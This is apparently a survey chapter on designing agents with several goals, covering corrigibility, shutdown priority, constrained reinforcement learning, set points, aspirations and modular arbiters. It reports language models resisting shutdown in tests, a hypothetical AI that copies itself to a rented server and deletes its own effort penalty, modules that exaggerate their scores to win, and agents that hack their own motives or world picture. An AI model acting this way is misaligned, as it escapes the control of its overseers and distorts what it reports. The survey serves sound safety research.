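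Under a strict order, the assistant would give up any amount of task performance to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing to defer. In the weighted sum, that chance lowers the expected score by only 0.068 points, while a better task result can raise it by up to 2. The weighted sum therefore avoids the problem of the two corridors, but it also lets a large enough benefit outweigh a small risk to safety.

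The contrast with scalar reward is therefore weaker than the impossibility result suggests. In the version of the game with many rounds, each round's weighted total is a single reward, and the assistant maximises the discounted sum of these rewards. The design succeeds because it rewards waiting and honesty, and because the one-round game contains no action that rewires the reward. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) also proves that any basic goal can be converted into a corrigible one, which suggests that corrigibility does not depend on a ranked list of goals. The practical benefit of separate heads is that engineers can test and improve one score, such as truthfulness, without disentangling it from the task score.

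The many-round guarantee is also much harder to use. Each margin must exceed 2·B_max·γ/(1 − γ), where B_max is the largest possible size of one round's total and γ is the discount factor. In the example, B_max is 101 and the smallest margin is 0.1, so γ must be below about 0.0005. Such an assistant would ignore almost everything after the current round. By Nayebi's formula, when c_min is −0.1, larger weights cannot satisfy the condition if γ is above about 0.05. Nayebi suggests limiting the size of the rewards in that case, but does not work out the resulting margins.

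Corrigibility also does not ensure a good result. In Nayebi's example, an action is worth −2 and shutting down is worth −1. If the person approves everything, a perfectly corrigible assistant waits for approval and then takes the more harmful option. The proof that people benefit on average assumes that they stop the assistant whenever they should expect its action to be worse than shutdown. The guarantees also assume that nobody has overwritten the heads. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can determine, for every altered agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate the criteria, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

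### Whether a shutdown instruction needs absolute priority

Benavoli and colleagues argue that one goal, obeying an instruction to shut down, needs a real priority order. They require that a robot never blocks a shutdown that a person has ordered and never causes one that the person has not ordered. They also require that its preferences about shutdown do not depend on its task, and vice versa. This last condition implies that the robot's utility is the sum of a shutdown part and a task part. They prove that such a robot can meet the first two conditions only if the shutdown part depends on the person's current instruction.

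The simplest design gives the robot a bonus for following instructions, which must be larger than anything it could gain by disobeying. If each task is worth up to 10 points, a bonus of 25 is enough for two tasks but not for three. As the number of tasks grows, any finite bonus eventually becomes too small. With an infinite bonus, the robot could not tell a good compliant plan from a bad one, because infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 8. A priority order solves both problems by having the robot compare plans first by whether they comply with the instruction, and then by their value for the task.

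This argument assumes that there is no upper limit to what the robot could gain. If the robot discounts the future by 0.99 per step and can earn at most 10 points per step, its total can never exceed 1,000, so a bonus of 1,001 would be enough. A finite bonus is less reliable when the robot can only influence the probability of compliance, since a large gain might then outweigh a slightly higher chance of failure. But absolute priority also has a drawback in that situation, because a robot that could always make its off switch a little more reliable would never make its deliveries.

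The researchers consider shutdown a more suitable top priority than "do not kill" because an instruction to shut down is fairly clear and people can prepare for its consequences. For example, a qualified pilot can be ready to take over when someone turns off an aircraft's autopilot.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that an agent needs a special design to obey when it matters most. A dog may prefer to eat something it has found in the street and still prefer to drop it when told to. Likewise, an agent could prefer to continue its work but prefer to stop if someone asks, either because it cares about people's wishes or because it takes the request as evidence of danger. This resembles the instruction-dependent utility that Benavoli and colleagues propose, with a finite bonus. It works if the agent cares enough about people's wishes, but a designer who wants absolute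 priority is unwilling to assume that.

Thorstad also points to a drawback of another approach, which trains agents to have no preference between shorter and longer lives. In one example, an agent collecting coins can press a button to extend its game from two steps to five. The trained agent chooses each length half the time, however many coins the longer game offers. Giving priority to the shutdown instruction avoids this problem, because until someone tells the agent to stop, it can rank its plans for staying on solely by how well they accomplish the task.

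A priority order still has to specify whose instructions count. Benavoli and colleagues model only one person and leave situations with several people and several AI systems to future work. If two authorised people give opposite instructions, the model does not determine which one the robot should obey. An intruder who can send the signal can also stop the robot, whatever it is doing. Thorstad questions whether people want the same obedience in all circumstances, and does not assume that an agent should never cause its own shutdown. If an agent's actions were about to lead to a catastrophe and nobody had noticed, people might want it to switch itself off, but the second condition of Benavoli and colleagues would forbid this.

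It may also be hard for a robot to learn such a priority from people's choices. If the training data do not record whether the person wanted a shutdown, the robot learns whichever choice most examples favour, so it prefers either always to shut down or always to stay on. If the data include the instruction but contain too few examples, the robot may obey in some situations and not in others. Benavoli and colleagues therefore suggest building in the shutdown part and learning only the task part, though they leave implementing the priority order to future work.

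Telling a language model that shutdown comes first is easier, but it does not guarantee that the model will act on that priority. Thorstad cites tests by Schlatter and colleagues in which Grok 4 still resisted shutdown 2% of the time after being told to put shutdown above everything else. In a later test by researchers at Google DeepMind, three leading models stopped resisting altogether once the instructions explained how to shut down.

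## Floors, set points and diminishing returns

Neither a strict priority order nor a weighted sum has a point at which a goal has been met well enough. If a priority order puts care for its surroundings first, the office robot gives up any number of deliveries for a slightly higher care score. In a weighted sum, the hundredth unit of a goal counts as much as the first. Designers can add such a point with a floor, a minimum that a goal must reach, or a set point, a target that is bad to miss in either direction. Diminishing returns are a gentler option, where each further unit of a goal adds less than the one before.

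### Floors

Researchers usually describe floors with a constrained Markov decision process. It has the states, actions and probabilities of an ordinary one, but several rewards, numbered from 0 to n. If Vᵢ(π) is the expected return of policy π on reward i, the agent's task is to

maximise V₀(π), subject to Vᵢ(π) ≥ cᵢ for every i from 1 to n

where the numbers cᵢ are the floors. With a floor of 3 on care and the same plan every day, the office robot rules out plan A (10, 0) and follows plan B (4, 4), which delivers more than plan C (0, 10). The owners did not need an exchange rate between deliveries and care, but they did need a sensible floor. At 5, only plan C would qualify and the robot would never leave its charger.

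If the floor applies to the average over many days and the robot may switch plans, it does better by following plan A on 70% of days and plan C on 30%, which averages (7, 3). This meets the floor, but the robot scrapes the furniture seven days out of ten. Owners who object to this need a floor that applies to each day or each run. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes a design of this kind by Sootla and colleagues. The agent tracks how much of its allowance remains and receives a reward of minus infinity once it exceeds it, so it aims to stay within the limit on practically every run.

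### How a floor becomes a moving weight

Most learning algorithms can maximise only one reward, so engineers convert the floor into a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier and written λ. The agent maximises

V₀(π) + λ(V₁(π) − c₁)

With a floor of 3 on care, plan A scores 10 − 3λ, plan B scores 4 + λ and plan C scores 7λ. Plan A scores highest when λ is below 1, and plan C does when λ is above 1. Plan B never scores highest, which is also true under any other weighted sum.

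Unlike an ordinary weight, however, λ changes. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use a standard rule that raises λ when the agent has fallen short of the floor and lowers it when the agent has exceeded it. For the robot, the rule is

new λ = old λ − η × (care score − 3), but never below 0

where η sets the size of the adjustment. If η is 0.1, a day of plan A raises λ by 0.3 and a day of plan C lowers it by 0.7. Starting from 0, the robot follows plan A for four days, which brings λ to 1.2. It then spends a day at its charger, λ falls to 0.5, and plan A wins again. From then on the robot repeats a ten-day cycle with seven days of plan A and three of plan C. It averages (7, 3), the best mixture available.

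No fixed λ would reliably produce this result. At λ = 1, plans A and C both score 7, but so does every mixture of them, including those that miss the floor. An ordinary problem with one reward always has a solution without randomisation, but the constrained problem may not. For this reason, Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) describes as seriously flawed the argument that a designer could find the right multiplier and then solve the ordinary problem.

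Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe a patrolling agent that must spend at least a third of its time at each of two outer posts and as much of the rest as possible at a central one. Tossing a fair coin at every step solves the problem, but no fixed combination of the three rewards ensures that an agent learns to do so. Their agent therefore treats λ as part of its state, learns what to do at each value, and keeps updating λ after training. They prove that, under standard conditions, the agent meets its floors in the long run with probability one. Its average main reward falls short of the best possible by at most ηB²/2, where B is the largest possible gap between a reward and its floor. For the robot, this limit is 2.45 deliveries a day, although the ten-day cycle loses none.

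*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) extends the point to every goal that is a convex function of how often the agent visits each state. In general, no fixed reward can express such a goal, so the paper treats the problem as a game in which one player chooses the policy and the other keeps changing the reward.

The adjustment of λ is hard to tune. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes λ as a learned penalty for violating the constraint. If the penalty reacts too slowly, the agent breaks the constraint, and if it reacts too strongly, the agent becomes overly cautious. Szepesvári simulated a problem with one state and two actions, updating λ and the policy at different speeds, and found that only the one updated more slowly settled down. When that was λ, the policy kept swinging between its extremes. He says almost all papers on constrained learning that use two speeds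 update λ more slowly. Engineers often damp the swings with a controller that also responds to how fast the violation is changing.

The swings can get worse when a neural network sets a separate multiplier for each state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a training method for such networks and proves that the multipliers converge under standard assumptions. Multipliers can also stabilise on physical robots. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), a multiplier sets how much a robot imitates demonstrations instead of pursuing its own reward. The multiplier rose above 1 early in training, when the robot's behaviour was far from the demonstrations, and later settled at around 0.3.

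### What a floor on an average costs

A floor on an average can force the best policy to randomise or to depend on where the agent starts. Szepesvári shows this with a two-state example. In the left state, the agent can stay and earn 0 on both rewards, or move right and earn +1 on the main reward and −1 on the second. In the right state, it earns +1 on both. Only the first step counts, and the floor on the second reward is 0.

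| Chance of starting on the left | Best policy in the left state |
|---|---|
| 50% | Always move |
| 75% | Stay with probability 2/3 |
| 100% | Always stay |

Starts on the right build up a surplus that the agent can use on the left. The best action in the left state therefore depends on how likely the agent was to start elsewhere, even though that likelihood doesn't affect the consequences of moving.

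Szepesvári points out that random choices are hard to defend where people expect accountability, as with self-driving cars. But forbidding them makes it NP-hard to check whether any policy meets the floors, which a computer can usually do efficiently when the agent may randomise.

### Set points

A floor does not discourage excess, and it leaves the main goal without a limit. Many needs of living things have both a lower and an upper limit. For example, a body temperature of 30 °C or 42 °C is dangerous for a human. Biologists use the word homeostasis for the processes that keep such quantities near their set points.

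Suppose an agent looks after two stocks that are 6 and 2 units below target. The penalty for each stock is its squared distance from the target, and the agent minimises the sum. Adding one unit to the first stock cuts its penalty by 11, from 36 to 25. Adding it to the second cuts that stock's penalty by only 3, from 4 to 1. If the agent has 6 units to distribute, it should give 5 to the first stock and 1 to the second.

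| Units given | Distances left | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 0 | 0 and 2 | 4 |
| 5 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| 4 and 2 | 2 and 0 | 4 |
| 3 and 3 | 3 short and 1 over | 10 |

With 100 units available, the agent with set points uses only 8, because a ninth would raise its penalty from 0 to 1. An agent that maximises the total stock uses all 100 and scores the same however it divides them.

Squaring the distance makes the agent spread its units across the stocks. If the penalty were the plain distance, the first three rows of the table would tie at 2. The problem of measurement units remains, because halving the unit used for one stock doubles its distance and quadruples its penalty.

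This agent still maximises the expected value of one number, the negative of its penalty. It stops at 8 units because that number is highest there, and an agent managing only one stock would stop at its target for the same reason.

### Diminishing returns

Some goals have no natural target. The owners may always prefer another delivery, but care less about the tenth than about the first. A concave score, such as the square root, can represent this. Adding the square roots of the two scores gives about 3.2 for plan A, 4 for plan B and about 3.2 for plan C, so the robot follows plan B. The first 4 points on a goal add 2 to the total, and the next 6 add only about 1.2.

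Unlike the ranking from a weighted sum, this result depends on where the scale starts. If the owners add 10 points to every score, plan A becomes (20, 10) and totals 7.63, while plan B becomes (14, 14) and totals 7.48. The robot then goes back to plan A and scrapes the furniture. A designer who uses diminishing returns therefore needs a meaningful zero, such as no deliveries at all or no change from the present.

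A concave score also makes an agent cautious about risk. Skalse and Abate compare a sure reward of 5 with an even chance of 11 or nothing. The gamble has the higher average reward, 5.5, but if the score is the square root of the reward, the sure reward scores 2.24 and the gamble averages 1.66. They prove that, apart from trivial cases, no Markovian reward can express this kind of caution about the total return.

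Unlike a set point, diminishing returns give an agent no level at which to stop pursuing a goal. They would lead it to divide 100 spare units more evenly between its goals, but it would still use all of them.

### Soft maximin

The worst-score rule ignores every goal except the lowest-scoring one. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2023), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, looked for a compromise between that rule and a plain sum. Their agent learns a separate value for each goal, transforms each value with a curve and adds the results when it chooses an action. The curve that did best in their tests was

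- f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above 0
- f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) if x is 0 or below

Each further gain on a goal counts for less, while the penalty for a loss grows exponentially with its size. If both goals start at 0, a loss on one therefore needs a larger gain on the other to make up for it.

| Loss on one goal | Gain needed on the other |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 594 |
| 3 | About 194 million |

The agent will therefore accept a small loss on one goal for a gain on another, but almost never a large loss, and the designer doesn't have to say in advance which goal has priority.

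The researchers tested the curve in very small simulated worlds. In one, an agent carries bottles along a corridor. It can hold two at a time, but then it may drop and break one. One reward covers fast delivery and the other penalises broken bottles. The researchers mainly compared the curve with a priority order that had a threshold on the safety goal. After 5,000 practice runs, the two methods performed equally well in three of the four worlds used for this comparison.

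While learning, the agent with the threshold sometimes stopped trying to deliver bottles, because its own exploratory moves made every route to the goal look too risky. The agent with the curve kept learning about both goals and made fewer mistakes. The researchers also expected the curve to work better than the threshold when they multiplied or divided the safety reward by up to 100. It did better in 5 of 16 cases and worse in 2. In a world where the agent has to push a box without getting it stuck in a corner, the threshold did better overall.

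Another test compared the curve with an older one, −e^(−x), which levels off completely for gains. The agent had to keep up its supplies of food and drink and could also collect gold. When each visit to the gold yielded 16 times as much as a visit to the food, the agent with the new curve spent 258 of its last 5,000 steps collecting gold, compared with 40 for the agent with the older curve. The agent with the new curve ended up with only slightly less food and drink. With the older curve, the agent visited the gold less often once each visit yielded more than a certain amount.

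These experiments established little about capable agents, but the idea has spread to the training of language models. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) includes a soft version of the minimum among its rules for combining several rewards from an AI model. The temperature, T, controls how soft the minimum is. In the usual formula, the combined score is −T times the logarithm of the sum of e^(−x/T) over the goals, where x is the score on each goal. The office robot would follow plan B at temperatures below about 12. Above that, the rule behaves more like a sum with equal weights, and plans A and C score higher. Pihlakas has since built eight test environments for set points, diminishing returns and shared resources, and has tried language models on similar tasks.

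### Whether set points make agents safer

Pihlakas argues that set points are a better basis for safe agents than open-ended maximisation. An agent that has reached all its targets can rest instead of searching for further improvements. If it does something harmful, the harm is more likely to stay local, because no target calls for unlimited resources. Having several set points also limits the effort put into any one goal, since a huge effort on one tends to push the others off target, and squaring the deviations penalises large ones heavily. Pihlakas also expects such an agent to accept correction and shutdown more readily. He applies the same reasoning to safety goals, because an agent with an unlimited safety goal might use every resource it could get to check that it had done no harm.

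One objection is that reaching a target is not the same as being sure of staying there. A commenter on Pihlakas's argument imagined an AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and builds a fortress around the bin to make theft slightly less likely. The squared penalty makes this easy to see, because on average it equals

(average stock − target)² + variance

An agent whose stock is on target on average can still improve its score by reducing the variance. Suppose the agent with 100 units has filled both stocks and has 92 units left. There is a 1% chance that someone will steal 6 units from one stock, which adds 0.36 to the expected penalty. If each unit spent on locks halves the remaining risk, the first unit cuts the expected penalty by 0.18 and the second by 0.09. Every further unit still reduces it slightly, so the agent spends all 92. In the earlier example, it stopped after 8 units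 only because nothing could disturb the stocks once they were full.

A small penalty for using resources would change this. If the penalty is 0.001 per unit, the agent buys eight locks and stops, because the ninth would save only 0.0007. The commenter anticipated such a remedy and imagined an AI that finds every thought and action slightly unpleasant. It would not build the fortress itself, but it could rent a server, copy its own code there and delete the part that makes effort unpleasant. The copy would then work without limit, with almost no effort from the original. The commenter thought that giving the AI other goals would not help, because it could pursue them while the copy built the fortress.

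Pihlakas agreed that this could happen and replied that set points are necessary for safety but not sufficient. He denied that building a helper has no downside for the original agent, since the original is responsible for whatever the helper does. He added that a properly built helper would respect the original's other set points and have diminishing returns on means such as walls, so it would eventually turn to something else. Finally, he argued that a request for 100 paperclips rarely means that 100 must stay in the bin for ever, and that someone will probably take them away.

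The last reply is the strongest. An agent that has to produce 100 paperclips once has much less reason to guard them than one that has to keep the number at 100, though it might still recount them endlessly. The replies about helpers mostly describe how a good helper would behave, but don't explain why the original agent would choose to build one. It would have reason to do so only if its own score included what the helper uses and damages. Diminishing returns on walls would send resources to other goals first, but an agent with resources to spare and nothing else to do would still gain by adding to the wall.

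### Aiming at an expected value

Another approach is to stop maximising. SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs agents that try to make an expected total equal a given value, which the researchers call an aspiration. This differs from satisficing because a satisficer accepts any result above a minimum, so it can still maximise.

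An aspiration on its own is not safe. An agent that has to restore the global mean temperature to its pre-industrial level could meet the target on average by randomising between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The project's basic algorithm tries to avoid such extremes by working in small steps:

1. For each state and action, the agent calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it could still reach.
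2. It gives each action a target, which is the current aspiration or, if the action cannot achieve that, the nearest value it can.
3. It picks one action with a target at or below the aspiration and one with a target at or above it, and randomises between them so that the average is right.
4. When it sees the result, it rescales the aspiration to fit what is now achievable.

The method provably meets the aspiration if the aspiration is achievable and the agent's model of the world is correct. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several measures. The aspiration is then a convex region of acceptable values, and the agent never combines the measures into one number. For example, a shopper might want ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each.

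For the office robot, the region could be an average between 4 and 6 on both goals. Following plan B every day qualifies, at (4, 4), and so does tossing a coin each day to choose between plans A and C, at (5, 5). Because many policies usually qualify, the designer can add further criteria. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring a low variance, which favours plan B, staying close to how people normally do the task, or avoiding states from which the agent could throw its surroundings into disorder. They advise against strictly minimising any such measure, because the agent would then be optimising again, and recommend a partly random choice that favours better scores.

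Simple rules for keeping an agent moderate can fail. In one of SatisfIA's examples, an agent has a week to collect 14 apples and can pick at most six a day. A rule meant to moderate its aspirations made it pick six on each of the first two days. A similar rule for its daily harvest made it wait four days and then pick six on each of the last two.

An aspiration for an average partly answers the objection about certainty. The squared penalty rewards every reduction in variance, whereas the aspiration only requires the expected total to be in the target region. If people ask for a 99% chance that the paperclips are in the bin, the agent has no reason to build a fortress to reach 99.99%. Without further criteria, however, the coin toss and the ice age remain acceptable.

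The objection about helpers still applies, because an agent that does not maximise might cause something else to do so. SatisfIA's researchers assume that people write the decision rule by hand rather than letting it emerge from training, an assumption that excludes agents consisting of a single large neural network. They acknowledge in a footnote that the problem could arise even with a hand-written rule. They suggest forbidding the agent from causing other agents to maximise, but consider this beyond the project's present scope.

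## Goals held by separate modules, and how conflicts are settled

An agent can keep its goals separate by giving each one a module, a part of the system that learns or evaluates for that goal alone. The office robot might have one module for deliveries, one for care and one for its battery. Each module forecasts how well every available plan will achieve its goal. The robot has only one body, so an arbiter, the part that settles conflicts, has to turn the three sets of forecasts into one movement.

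Suppose the battery is low and the robot has four plans. It can finish its round slowly and run the battery flat. It can dash straight to the charger, scraping whatever is in its way. It can dash there but drop off some parcels on the way. Or it can do a short, careful round and then charge for a while.

| Plan | Deliveries | Care | Battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full round | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Dash | 0 | 0 | 10 |
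| Dash with parcels | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| Short round | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Four common rules for the arbiter give four different answers.

- **Summing.** The arbiter adds the three scores, which gives 12, 10, 15 and 12. The robot dashes with parcels.
- **Urgency.** The module with the most at stake decides alone. If the stake is the gap between a module's best and worst scores, it is 6 for deliveries, 6 for care and 10 for the battery. The robot dashes.
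- **Voting.** Each module has one vote, which goes to the plan it scores highest. The full round wins by two votes to one.
- **Bargaining.** In the mathematician John Nash's model, the parties choose the option with the largest product of their gains over what they would get without a deal. If the robot stops dead when there is no deal, every module gets 0 and the products are 0, 0, 45 and 64. The robot does the short round.

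Bargaining gives another answer if the robot may choose at random. A coin toss between the full round and the dash with parcels averages (5.5, 3.5, 4.5), whose product is about 87.

### How the rules fail

When an agent adds up its modules' scores, the module with the largest numbers can determine the choice by itself. If the battery module used units that made its scores more than six times as large, the plain dash would have the highest total and the other two modules would have no influence. This is the problem of units again, but it is easier to overlook when separate teams build the modules.

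Summing can also produce a compromise that serves no goal. Suppose the robot stands where three corridors meet, with a parcel at the end of one, a spill to wipe up at the end of another, and the charger at the end of the third. Each is four steps away and worth 10 points on arrival, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step. As in one version of van Seijen and colleagues' fruit-collecting agent, each module calculates its values as if the robot will afterwards pursue only that module's goal.

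| Next step | Forecasts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 5.90 + 5.90 + 5.90 | 17.71 |
| Enter one corridor | 6.56 + 5.31 + 5.31 | 17.19 |

Waiting has the higher total at every step, so the robot never moves. Modules that forecast what the whole robot will actually do would avoid this, because they would learn that waiting achieves nothing.

With the urgency rule, the typical failure is dithering. Suppose deliveries have a constant urgency of 5.5 until the robot reaches the parcel shelf, which is four minutes from the charger. Each minute of driving raises the battery's urgency by 1, and each minute of charging lowers it by 2. The robot leaves the charger when the battery's urgency has fallen to 4. Two minutes later, the battery's urgency is 6, so the robot turns back. The battery's urgency is 8 when the robot arrives. It charges for two minutes and sets off again, repeating the cycle without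 ever reaching the shelf. A simple remedy is to make the robot switch only when another goal is more urgent by some margin. With a margin of 3, the robot charges until the battery's urgency is 2, and that urgency has risen only to 6 when it reaches the shelf.

Voting ignores how much is at stake, so two modules can outvote the battery module and leave the robot stopped in a corridor with a flat battery. The result also depends on how the designer divides up the goals. If the battery had one module for charge and another for wear, and both favoured the dash, the vote would be tied. Majority votes can also form a cycle, as in the earlier example of three plans and three goals.

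Under several of these rules, a module can gain by exaggerating. If the care module doubled its scores, the totals would be 18, 10, 16 and 16. The robot would switch to the full round, and the true care score would rise from 1 to 6. Doubling has no effect in Nash's model, because it doubles every product. But if the battery module claimed that it would get 2 without a deal, when it would really get 0, the products for the dash with parcels and the short round would be 35 and 32. The robot would switch to the dash with parcels, and the true battery score would rise from 4 to 9.

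A module has a reason to exaggerate only if its training rewards it for getting its way, so a module trained to forecast accurately has none. But designers may not control what modules are rewarded for if the modules emerge by themselves. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that larger agents consist of interacting subagents with their own preferences, and suggests that finding these subagents could allow precise corrections. *Selection processes for subagents* considers subagents that in effect vote or trade. It expresses doubt that making all of a brain's subagents smarter would necessarily make the whole brain pursue what people would want on reflection.

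Some arbiters blend movements instead of choosing between plans. *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* (2026) describes an agent with four controllers, which stabilise, avoid, approach and explore. Each controller proposes a movement and a priority p, and the arbiter weights the movement in proportion to e^p. Priorities of 2, 1, 0 and 0 give weights of about 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. If the top priority rises to 5, its weight rises to 97%, so the most urgent controller acts almost alone.

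Averaging the movements that different controllers propose can be worse than following any one of them. If one controller steers left around a pillar and another steers right, the average goes straight into it. In the insect-inspired agent, another learned layer after the arbiter could in principle correct such mistakes.

### One learner or one for each need

*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) tested whether separate modules help an agent that has to meet several needs. The agent lived on a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different corner. It could see only the nine cells around it and its four internal levels, one for each resource. Each level started at 0.5, had a set point of 5 and fell by 0.004 per step. Collecting a resource raised the matching level while the others kept falling.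 Each agent had a single run of 30,000 steps, so it had to learn while its levels were falling.

One design was a single deep Q-network, a neural network that forecasts the return from each action. Its reward was the reduction in a combined measure of all four deviations from the set points. The modular design had a separate network for each need, with a reward based on that need alone. It added the four forecasts for each action and usually took the action with the highest total. Both designs had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters. The researchers chose the discount factor that worked best for the single network and used it for both designs, which if anything favoured the single network.

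The modular agent needed much less deliberate exploration. Both agents began by moving at random, and the researchers varied the number of steps it took for random moves to fall to 1%, from one to 10,000. The single network did better with longer exploration. With only one step, the modular agent did at least as well as the best single networks. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that when the need for one resource sends the agent to a new corner, the other modules learn about that corner too.

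In another test, the researchers fixed one internal level at 20 halfway through each run and watched the other three. Across 50 runs of each design, the modular agent kept its levels stable, while the single network's remaining levels were badly disturbed and did not clearly recover.

This second result is weaker evidence for modules than it looks, because the two designs also had different reward formulas. The single network's measure was the square root of the sum of the deviations' fourth powers:

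D = √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴)

For a module with only one deviation, d, the same formula gives d². Holding one level at 20 leaves a permanent deviation of 15. If the agent then corrects another level that is 1 unit off target, the module for that level earns 1 point. Under the published formula, the single network earns √50,626 − √50,625, or about 0.002, so it had almost no reward for meeting the other needs. A single network rewarded for reducing the plain sum of squares would not have had this problem, but the experiment did not include one.

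The group's journal paper, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports similar advantages in various environments. It adds that modular agents coped well as the number of needs grew, and attributes this partly to more efficient representation. No direct replication seems to have appeared. Such tasks do not require modules, because Dulberg and colleagues' single network also reached its set points reliably when nobody interfered.

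The experiment concerns how agents learn, and provides little evidence about how they should settle conflicts. The modular agent made its choices using a weighted sum of its four forecasts, with equal weights. Dulberg and colleagues suggest trying a more complex arbiter, such as another learner that adjusts the weight of each need as conditions change.

### Many weak constraints

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, proposes spreading motivation much more widely than across a handful of modules. The title refers to a scenario in which a machine programmed to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on an intravenous drip. Loosemore argues that such scenarios assume one particular design, which he calls Canonical Logical AI, with a list of goals written as explicit statements and a utility function that assigns a number to each state of the world. In this design, a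 mistake in one statement can misdirect everything the machine does.

Loosemore's alternative is "swarm relaxation", in which many small elements, most of which need not represent anything recognisable, keep adjusting to one another to satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. No single constraint can determine the result. Motivation would work the same way. The idea of helping people would be tied to thousands of others, such as consent, distress and deception, and a plan to drug everyone would conflict with most of them. Loosemore concludes that this design is far less vulnerable to a single point of failure. He adds that nobody has built a logical AI with general intelligence, whereas the world's roughly seven billion people are all swarm relaxation systems.

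Loosemore also thinks the drip scenario is incoherent. A highly intelligent machine would know that its reasoning can go wrong, yet if its programmers told it that the drip plan resulted from a design error, it would have to answer that it did not care. He finds it hard to believe that an intelligent system could tolerate this contradiction.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Loosemore quotes at length, had already answered a similar argument. He thinks people who reason this way imagine a spirit inside the machine that reads its code and corrects the programmers' mistakes. A machine has only its code, and code that tells it to do what the programmers meant can also contain mistakes. Herd and colleagues make the related point that if people wrote the goals by hand, the machine uses its intelligence to pursue those goals, not to interpret them. A machine could therefore understand that its programmers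 had made an error and have no goal that gave it a reason to act on that knowledge.

That reply applies only to the logical design, not to the swarm. A more direct objection to the swarm is that its weak constraints may not fail independently. Suppose a system has 101 constraints, each with a 10% chance of being wrong about some new situation. If the errors are independent, the chance that most of the constraints are wrong is far below one in a billion. If the errors all come from the same misleading experience, that chance could be as high as 10%. Loosemore's argument depends on the errors being close to independent, and he gives little reason to expect this in a system that learns all its concepts together.

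A distributed system can have a single point of failure. For example, a neural network trained on one reward stores its knowledge across millions of connections, but an error in the reward can affect all of them.

### Why curing one kind of goal change worsens another

Herd and colleagues interpret Loosemore's proposal as a kind of centre of gravity, in which so many concepts carry motivational value that a change in the meaning of one hardly affects the agent's overall motivation. They agree that this would help with one problem, but they distinguish four ways an agent's goals can change and find that the remedies for them conflict.

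- **Motivation drift** is a change in what the agent values, as when a person learns to like mushrooms.
- **Representation drift** is a change in how the agent understands the things it values. Someone might decide that cows are pets and start protecting them.
- **Motivation hacking** is a deliberate change by the agent to its own motives, to make them easier to satisfy.
- **Representation hacking** is a deliberate change to the agent's picture of the world, so that its goals seem to be met. An agent that values rabbits might simulate them instead of looking after real ones.

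Motivation drift can occur even if the goals are fixed in code, because the agent's understanding of them will change as it keeps learning. For example, an agent that starts by making people happy in ordinary ways may later conclude that forcing heroin on them better fits the goal's definition.

People have some protection against this because value spreads by association. Someone who helps the poor for religious reasons often continues after losing their faith, because helping has become valuable in itself. But the same process causes motivation drift, and it makes simulated successes attractive because they resemble real ones.

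| Kind of change | Values spread by association | Fixed goals, plans judged by predicted results |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation drift | A risk | Eliminated |
| Representation drift | Much reduced | Possibly catastrophic |
| Motivation hacking | A risk | Reduced |
| Representation hacking | A risk | Reduced if the goals exclude simulations |

The protection against motivation hacking in the last column comes from judging plans by the agent's present goals rather than by total future reward. Herd and colleagues imagine a device that would put someone in permanent ecstasy without harming their health. A person who adds up future rewards would accept it, but one who asks whether it would advance their present goals would refuse, because using it would make them stop caring about those goals. Judging plans by present goals requires predicting the state of the world each plan would produce, which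 takes far more computation than relying on a learned habit of valuing certain things. The researchers suggest a hybrid in which habit guides the agent's thoughts and full prediction guides its actions.

Having several goals does not resolve this dilemma. A robot with fixed modules for deliveries, care and battery has three definitions, rather than one, that can drift in meaning. Separate modules would help only if their definitions drifted in different directions and the arbiter could detect the disagreement.

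### What brains suggest

Animals are the usual evidence that intelligence can work with many separate goals. Vamplew and colleagues point out that animals monitor even one nutrient, salt, through several systems, including taste receptors, signals connected with swallowing and detectors of the blood's concentration. Animals also meet their needs on different timescales, responding to pain immediately but tolerating hunger for hours or days.

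The brain releases dopamine, a chemical messenger, mainly when a reward is better than expected. Dopamine therefore seems to signal errors in prediction and not reward itself, though it might look like the brain's single reward signal. Vamplew and colleagues also cite a model by the researcher Steven Byrnes with three kinds of dopamine signal. One carries prediction errors about basic goals, another carries prediction errors about the execution of movements, and the third trains other predictions.

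Studies of human movement offer some behavioural evidence for separate modules. *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* compared models of people who had to follow a path, collect targets and avoid obstacles. A model with a separate module for each task fit the human data best overall. Telling people to avoid obstacles hardly changed how many targets they collected. But this model still chose the move with the highest value, so separate modules do not rule out a common scale.

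Many neuroscientists think the brain values different things on a single scale, which they call a common currency. Sripada (2026) reviews the evidence in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*. Activity in two brain regions, the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, rises with the expected value of things as different as food, money and attractive faces. It also predicts how people will trade one for another. Sripada also argues that without a common scale, a brain would have to store a separate trade-off for every pair of goods and revise them all whenever one good changed.

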